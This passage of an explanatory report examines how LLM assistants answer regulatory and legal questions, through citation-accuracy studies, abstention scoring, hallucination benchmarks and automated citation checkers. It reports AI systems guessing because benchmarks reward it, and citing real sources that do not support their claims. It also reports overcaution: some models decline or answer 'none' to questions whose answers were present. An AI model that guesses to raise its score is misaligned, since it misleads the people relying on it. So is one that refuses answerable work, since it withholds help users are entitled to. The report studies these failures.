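The 2026 EU AI Act Q&A Challenge, described in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, is better for finding omissions. Each of its 110 open questions about the EU's artificial intelligence law comes with up to five points that a correct answer must contain and, in most cases, the articles it should cite.

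The organisers invited about 50 companies, university labs and individuals to enter, and five submitted assistants built for the purpose. These competed against three off-the-shelf baselines. Two used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one with web search and the other with five excerpts from the Act supplied by a basic retrieval program. The third was an unnamed model from early 2025 with built-in search.

GPT-5.4 judged the answers. A human reviewer checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with all of them. The table shows two measures, in percent. An answer counts as fully correct only if it contains every required point. The reference score is the share of expected references that the answer gave, including the paragraph if the answer key specifies one. "Pushback" means the user challenged the first answer.

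| System | Fully correct | Fully correct, pushback | References | References, pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 89.1 | 86.4 | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| Ansvar AI | 90.3 | 87.0 | 95.7 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5.5, basic retrieval (baseline) | 89.4 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.5, web search (baseline) | 89.1 | 84.8 | 89.7 | 82.3 |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2 | 80.0 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| Anonymous company | 80.6 | 85.2 | 67.7 | 61.6 |
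| 2025 model with search (baseline) | 70.9 | 76.7 | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| Anonymous university lab | 62.7 | 61.8 | 66.0 | 51.3 |

Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three baselines overall, both with and without pushback. But the overall score combines eight measures, including speed, tone and brevity. On correctness alone, neither did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval. Ansvar led that baseline by about one question out of 110 without pushback, and the baseline came first with pushback.

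The two winners did cite more of the exact paragraphs, and Pharos also gave far fewer unnecessary references than the others. The GPT-5.5 baselines gave roughly one unexpected reference for every expected one, although some of these may have been relevant.

Across all the systems, the correctness of an answer was only weakly correlated with the correctness of its references (rank correlation 0.18), so a user can't infer much about one from the other.

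#### Dropped conditions and wrong paragraphs

Many of the wrong answers left something out. When asked what a company must do if it suspects that a high-risk AI system it uses presents a risk, Pharos answered that the company must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor, but didn't explain how serious the risk has to be. Asked when a provider may process sensitive personal data to correct bias, Pharos listed safeguards such as access controls but omitted the need to comply with data protection law.

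The marking of two questions is open to doubt. Both were about whether certain AI systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as systems that remove duplicate records, count as high-risk. The answer key required a clear no, and the judge rejected "not necessarily". The tested systems failed these two questions most often. But the Act treats any Annex III system that profiles people as high-risk, as the organisers themselves explain in their material for the pushback test, so "not necessarily" may be the better answer.

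Every system cited the right article more often than the right paragraph. For a question about duties and exceptions for AI systems that interact directly with people, the answer key listed Articles 50.1 and 50.4. All eight systems missed at least one of them, with or without pushback.

#### What happened after pushback

In the pushback test, the question followed a long conversation about the Act. After the first answer, the user wrote that it seemed incorrect and perhaps contained hallucinations, then asked the question again, and only the second answer counted.

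After the complaint, GPT-5.5 with web search lost about four points on correctness and seven on references, while GPT-5.5 with basic retrieval hardly changed. Two of the weaker systems became more accurate, probably because they had a second chance to work out the answer.

This was a mild form of pressure. The user only asked the system to consider whether something was wrong, while the officer in Norland proposed a wrong answer, "ten days". The test added the long conversation and the challenge together, so it can't show how much each mattered. The published scores also don't show how many correct first answers the systems abandoned.

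#### Limits of the challenge

The regulatory consultancy regenold, which has a commercial interest in the field, organised and funded the challenge and wrote the questions. Contestants could ask to be anonymous after seeing their own results, and the two with the lowest overall scores did.

The AI Act is also an unusually easy subject, because lawyers, consultants and journalists have discussed it far more than most regulation. The same systems would probably do worse on an obscure circular.

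The answer key reflects the law as of 1 May 2026. An amendment took effect on 27 July, and testing continued until mid-August, so a system could lose marks for describing the new rules correctly. The judge checked only whether the required points were present. An answer could include all of them, add a false claim and still count as fully correct. The organisers did not test whether the retrieved text supported each claim, partly because this would have required contestants to reveal how their search works.

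### Research agents with web search

Research agents search the web many times and then write a report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the cited pages support the claims in these reports. The team, at the consulting firm PwC, gave 14 models 130 general research questions. A program extracted each claim with its citation and tried to open the cited page. An LLM judge then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows the percentages for seven of the models.

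| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Claim is supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

For the 11 proprietary models, the judge found support for 39–77% of the cited claims. The three open-weight models scored 24–51% and usually failed to produce a report with valid citations. A reader who clicks a few links will nearly always find a working page on the right topic, which makes a report look more reliable than it is.

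Some of the 23–61% of claims that failed may still be true, because the judge also failed a claim if the page didn't mention it or if the evidence was unclear. The program may also have connected some sentences to the wrong source, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences without citations, including any that were the model's own comments. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but don't report how often it was right.

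Citations seemed to become less accurate as models searched more. Sources supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims when it made at most two tool calls, 46% with ten and 17% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% with two calls to 58% with 150. The quality of the links and the relevance of the sources hardly changed. Onweller and colleagues think that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. Longer research may also lead a model to write more ambitious reports, with more sentences that no single page supports. A long list of searches therefore doesn't show that the citations are accurate.

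Other tests have found much higher rates of support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the cited page supported 78% of claims from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a study of AI-written investment reports, the citations failed to verify 10–20% of the claims. One of these reports stated that the UK's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the regulator's page it cited gives the date as 3 November.

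These studies used different questions, models and rules for matching claims to sources, so none of their figures can serve as a general error rate. They also provide little direct evidence about rulebooks.

### Does retrieval change the kind of error?

The studies are consistent with the idea that retrieval makes fabricated citations rarer, and that the main remaining problem is real sources that don't support the claims they're cited for. With retrieval, a model can copy a reference from a retrieved document instead of inventing one. The commercial legal tools mostly cited real cases but often misdescribed them, and the research agents linked to real pages that didn't support their claims.

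Still, unsupported citations can make up a larger share of bad citations without becoming more numerous. Suppose a model gives 100 citations from memory, of which 20 are fabricated and 20 are unsupported. If retrieval removes 18 of the fabricated citations and changes nothing else, the unsupported share of the bad citations rises from 50% to 91%, although their number is still 20. Retrieval replaces fabricated citations with unsupported ones only if it also produces new unsupported citations. It may do this by supplying plausible but irrelevant passages, or by leading a model to cite something for every sentence.

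None of these studies isolates the effect of retrieval on whether answers match the sources they cite. Magesh and colleagues compared the tools with GPT-4, but their hallucination rate combines false statements with unsupported citations, and the tools may have differed from GPT-4 in more than retrieval. Onweller and colleagues did not test a version without search for comparison. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, no benchmark yet checks every step from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

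Fabrication has also become rarer because models have improved. In the Thai study, the strongest models invented almost no citations even without retrieval, but they often cited different provisions from those the court had relied on. Retrieval therefore doesn't fully explain either the decline in fabricated citations or the unsupported ones that remain. To separate the effect of retrieval from that of better models, researchers would have to give the same model the same questions with and without retrieval, then classify every citation as fabricated, unsupported or sound.

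## Declining to answer and checking citations

A wrong answer about a rule does no harm if the model declines to give it or someone catches it before acting on it. Declining also lets an assistant get below the minimum error rate that singletons (facts that appear only once in the training data) cause in base models, but the usual tests discourage it.

### Why models guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses an LLM judge, which may still score a fair answer with some hallucinations higher than "I don't know".

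On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while declining scores zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that declines when unsure. Developers who choose training methods by benchmark scores will tend to choose methods that produce guessing. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

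Kalai and colleagues propose putting a price on errors and stating it in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Answering is better than declining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The −*pt* on both sides cancels, leaving *p* > *t*.

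With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. Suppose the compliance officer in Norland asks for the notification deadline, and a model without the rulebook is 80% confident in "five business days". The expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should decline. At 95% confidence the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. On an ordinary benchmark it should answer in both cases.

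The scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues only works if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In Dahl and colleagues' tests on American case law, GPT-4's confidence exceeded its accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. If that gap also applied at 90% confidence, only 71% of those answers would be right, and the model would lose an average of 1.9 points per answer. Models may also ignore the instruction to answer only when confident. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They don't report how models behave under the scoring rule.

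### How often current models decline

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures both knowledge and guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. It asks factual questions in six fields, including law, business and health. The original version had 6,000 questions, and version 1.1, from October 2026, leaves out those that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

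$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

This formula leaves out correct answers. A model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. The Decoder explains that a high rate is a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Of the models on that page, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score and Claude Fable 5.1 has the most right answers. Some of the figures below are published, and the rest are approximate because they are calculated from the published ones.

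| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Partly right or declined (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 4.6 | 37 | 11 | 54 |

Which model is better depends on what an error costs. If errors cost nothing, Claude is ahead by 68 to 59. Gemini overtakes it once a wrong answer costs more than about half a point. At the nine-point penalty from the Norland example, Claude would score −130 per 100 questions and Gemini about +17. (Artificial Analysis deducts only one point, and both models might decline more often if the instructions mentioned nine.)

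Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score is outside the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly. It must have declined, or only partly answered, roughly half or more of them.

Newer models are not always more cautious. On the older question set, OpenAI's guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic's rose from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, but the newer model also got slightly more questions right, so its net score stayed level (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places for accuracy, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but accuracy doesn't show how often they guess.

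Developers' own hallucination rates can look very different from those published by outside evaluators. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then gave 2% later the same day. Neither figure is comparable with the 51% from Artificial Analysis, and a buyer who sees "hallucination rate" in a brochure needs to ask what it is a percentage of.

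### When the right authority is missing

AA-Omniscience tests recall, so a model that declines has missed an answer that exists. In compliance work, the material given to the model may not contain the right rule. Demir tested this using the questions in which a model picks one of five holdings for a cited American case. He added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions he replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

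In one example, a court declines to introduce a remedy that looks better for the appellant only in hindsight. The correct holding has been replaced with one about remedies that someone failed to pursue in time. All six generative language models in the test chose the replacement.

The other four systems were decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The company TypeSafe released the first of these, Jev, in September 2026. The table gives percentages.

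| System | Right, original five-option test | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 78.3 | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 84.9 | 41.0 | 9.5 |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 88.1 | 56.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision model) | 72.2 | 60.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2 | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6 | 61.6 | 7.0 |
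| Mistral Small | 70.9 | 65.1 | 7.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6 | 67.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2 | 81.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4 | 85.6 | 2.1 |

Accuracy on the original test poorly predicts how a model behaves when the right holding is missing. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GLM 5.3 Flash did about equally well on the original questions, but Claude was much more likely to pick a wrong holding when none was right. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best balance of the two errors among the generative models, but it still chose a wrong holding more than a third of the time.

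These are small or inexpensive models, and Demir ran those that can reason at their lowest reasoning setting. The flagship models may do better, though Demir cites earlier work in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining. The test covers only one kind of absence. A rule can also be missing because a regulator has repealed it or because it belongs to another country, and a model may find those cases easier or harder to notice.

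Demir combined two systems, accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option and sending the rest to a person. On the questions used for this comparison, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews, where the right holding was on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The combination is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary review. The reviewer's workload would be larger than 12.7%, since it would also include questions that the system was right to flag.

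If a wrong citation is ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half the questions to a person and reduces wrong citations to about 2% or less. Demir knows of no estimate of the true ratio for legal research, and it presumably varies a lot between a first draft and a filing with a regulator.

### What caution costs

A model can avoid wrong citations by refusing almost everything. Before any extra training, the small open model Qwen3-8B chose a holding in only 21.8% of Demir's questions that had no correct one, a lower rate than any of the ten systems in the table. But it also answered "none" to 58.1% of the questions that did have a correct holding. After training on 10,000 questions with their correct answers, it answered "none" to 7.2% of the questions with a correct holding and chose a holding in 38.1% of the questions without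 one.

Other tests show the same drawback. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 declined to answer about a third of the two-section questions about US drug labels, although the labels contained the answers. Most of the models asked about ISO's software vocabulary rejected more than half of its true definitions. After a refusal, the user usually only has to do an extra search, but a user who gets too many refusals may stop using the tool or switch to one that guesses.

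Decision models let the user adjust this balance. They give a probability for "none of these", and a firm can choose how high it must be before the system abstains. Changing this threshold doesn't make the model more accurate, though. When the threshold was set so that pplx-decider abstained unnecessarily as often as Gemini, it recognised 57.7% of the questions with no correct holding among the options, compared with Gemini's 62.2%.

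Taranukhin and Shwartz list several useful responses between a full answer and a refusal: narrowing the answer, asking for a missing fact, warning the user and correcting a false premise. To try out their scoring method, they wrote three possible answers to each of six legal questions, including a blanket refusal. The refusals contained no unsupported claims but left out procedural information that the law supported.

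Suppose the officer in Norland doesn't say what share of the firm's client money the downgraded bank holds. A model given Rule 7.3 can reply that the firm has five business days if the share is more than 20%, and ask what the share is, instead of guessing or refusing to answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz tested no models, so their exercise doesn't show how often models respond this way.

### Catching false citations automatically

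Liu and colleagues, who compared eight generations of ChatGPT, also tested whether AI systems can find false citations in a finished text. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in US appeals courts before 2022 and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 statements by older language models about what a case had decided, and checked each statement by hand. About a quarter of the citations in the resulting collection were false.

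The systems were agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American judgments. The table shows the percentage of errors in the 390 test excerpts that each of four agents found. The last row shows the percentage of each agent's reported errors that were real. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent and was running Claude Opus 4.8.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
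|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 100 | 94 | 100 | 58 |
| The name and reference belong to different cases | 100 | 84 | 100 | 49 |
| The quotation is inaccurate | 95 | 72 | 79 | 31 |
| The case doesn't support the claim | 83 | 66 | 60 | 46 |
| The page number is wrong | 53 | 4 | 19 | 19 |
| All errors | 84 | 63 | 67 | 41 |
| Justified alarms | 41 | 76 | 17 | 12 |

For the three stronger agents, checking whether a source exists was easiest, checking a quotation was harder, and checking whether the source supports the claim was hardest. One search can show whether a source exists. Checking a quotation requires the full text, and checking support also requires understanding both the text and the claim.

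Two features of the test make the scores higher than they would be in practice. First, Liu and colleagues invented references by citing law reports that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*, whereas fabricated references in practice are more likely to name a genuine series and a plausible page. Second, most of the unsupported claims came from the 300 statements by older models. Of these, 258 were wrong, so an agent that flagged nearly all 300 would have scored well.

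Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors, mainly because many free copies of judgments lack the official page numbers, and about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Rulebooks should be easier in this respect, because regulators number their paragraphs and print the numbers in the text.

#### False alarms

About six in ten of the errors GPT-5 flagged were false alarms. The proportion would be higher in a document with fewer bad citations than the test excerpts. Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more errors. A firm choosing between them has to make a trade-off, much as it does when setting a threshold for abstention.

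Gaps in the database caused some of the false alarms. The test contained 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find. Gemini flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. The better agents looked elsewhere. GPT-5, for instance, confirmed one unpublished ruling by finding another court document that cited it. The same problem would arise with a paywalled standard or a circular that a regulator has removed from its website, so checkers should look further after a failed search instead of treating it as proof of fabrication.

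Thorough checking is also slow. GPT-5 took an average of 15 steps per excerpt, although half the excerpts cited at most two cases. Reaching the 30-step limit accounted for 37% of the errors it missed. Without search tools, it found 58% of the errors instead of 84%.

### Checking a regulatory answer

These results suggest an order for checking an answer about a regulator's rules, starting with the step that takes the least effort. The examples are the wrong answers from Norland.

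1. Look up each cited document and provision in the regulator's own publication. This catches Rule 7.14, which doesn't exist.
2. Check who issued the text, whether it binds the firm, and whether it was in force on the relevant date. This catches the code from neighbouring Sudland and the old ten-day deadline.
3. Compare every quotation and number with the text. This catches the invented 25% threshold.
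4. Give a second model, preferably from another developer, the provision and each claim, and ask whether one supports the other. Allow it to answer "no" or "can't tell", and send any disagreement to a person. This should catch Rule 4.6, which is about a different event.
5. Search for conditions, exceptions, definitions and transitional provisions that the answer leaves out, such as the 20% condition.
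6. Have someone who knows the field read the governing provision and decide.

The first step has the best evidence. Searches identified nearly all the nonexistent cases in the test by Liu and colleagues, and a database lookup alone identified almost 20,000 invented citations in the Thai study. This step needs a complete and current list of provisions, which the regulator is usually best placed to supply.

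There is good evidence that selecting text by date improves answers, but the French and German studies applied the date before the model answered and didn't test it as a check afterwards. The evidence on quotations comes from agents reading American judgments. An ordinary program can compare a quotation with a rule word for word with very little computation, as long as the text extracted from the PDF is clean.

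Support for the fourth step comes from Demir's paired models and the agents that Liu and colleagues tested, again only on American case law. A second model can make the same mistakes as the first, so Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend that an expert confirm a model's assessment of any high-risk claim.

The fifth step has the weakest evidence. Even the best search system for the Korean research rules found all the necessary articles for fewer than half the questions.

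None of these studies measures how many errors a human reviewer catches in answers about regulation, or tests the six steps together. Reviewers also miss mistakes. While checking false alarms, Liu and colleagues found more than ten real mistakes in the original briefs, which lawyers had written before ChatGPT existed. One brief quoted a court as writing "so theoretical and broad" when the court had written "so abstract and sweeping". The earlier steps can show a reviewer which citations to read first, but if a firm will act on the answer, the reviewer still has to read the rule and the provisions around it.
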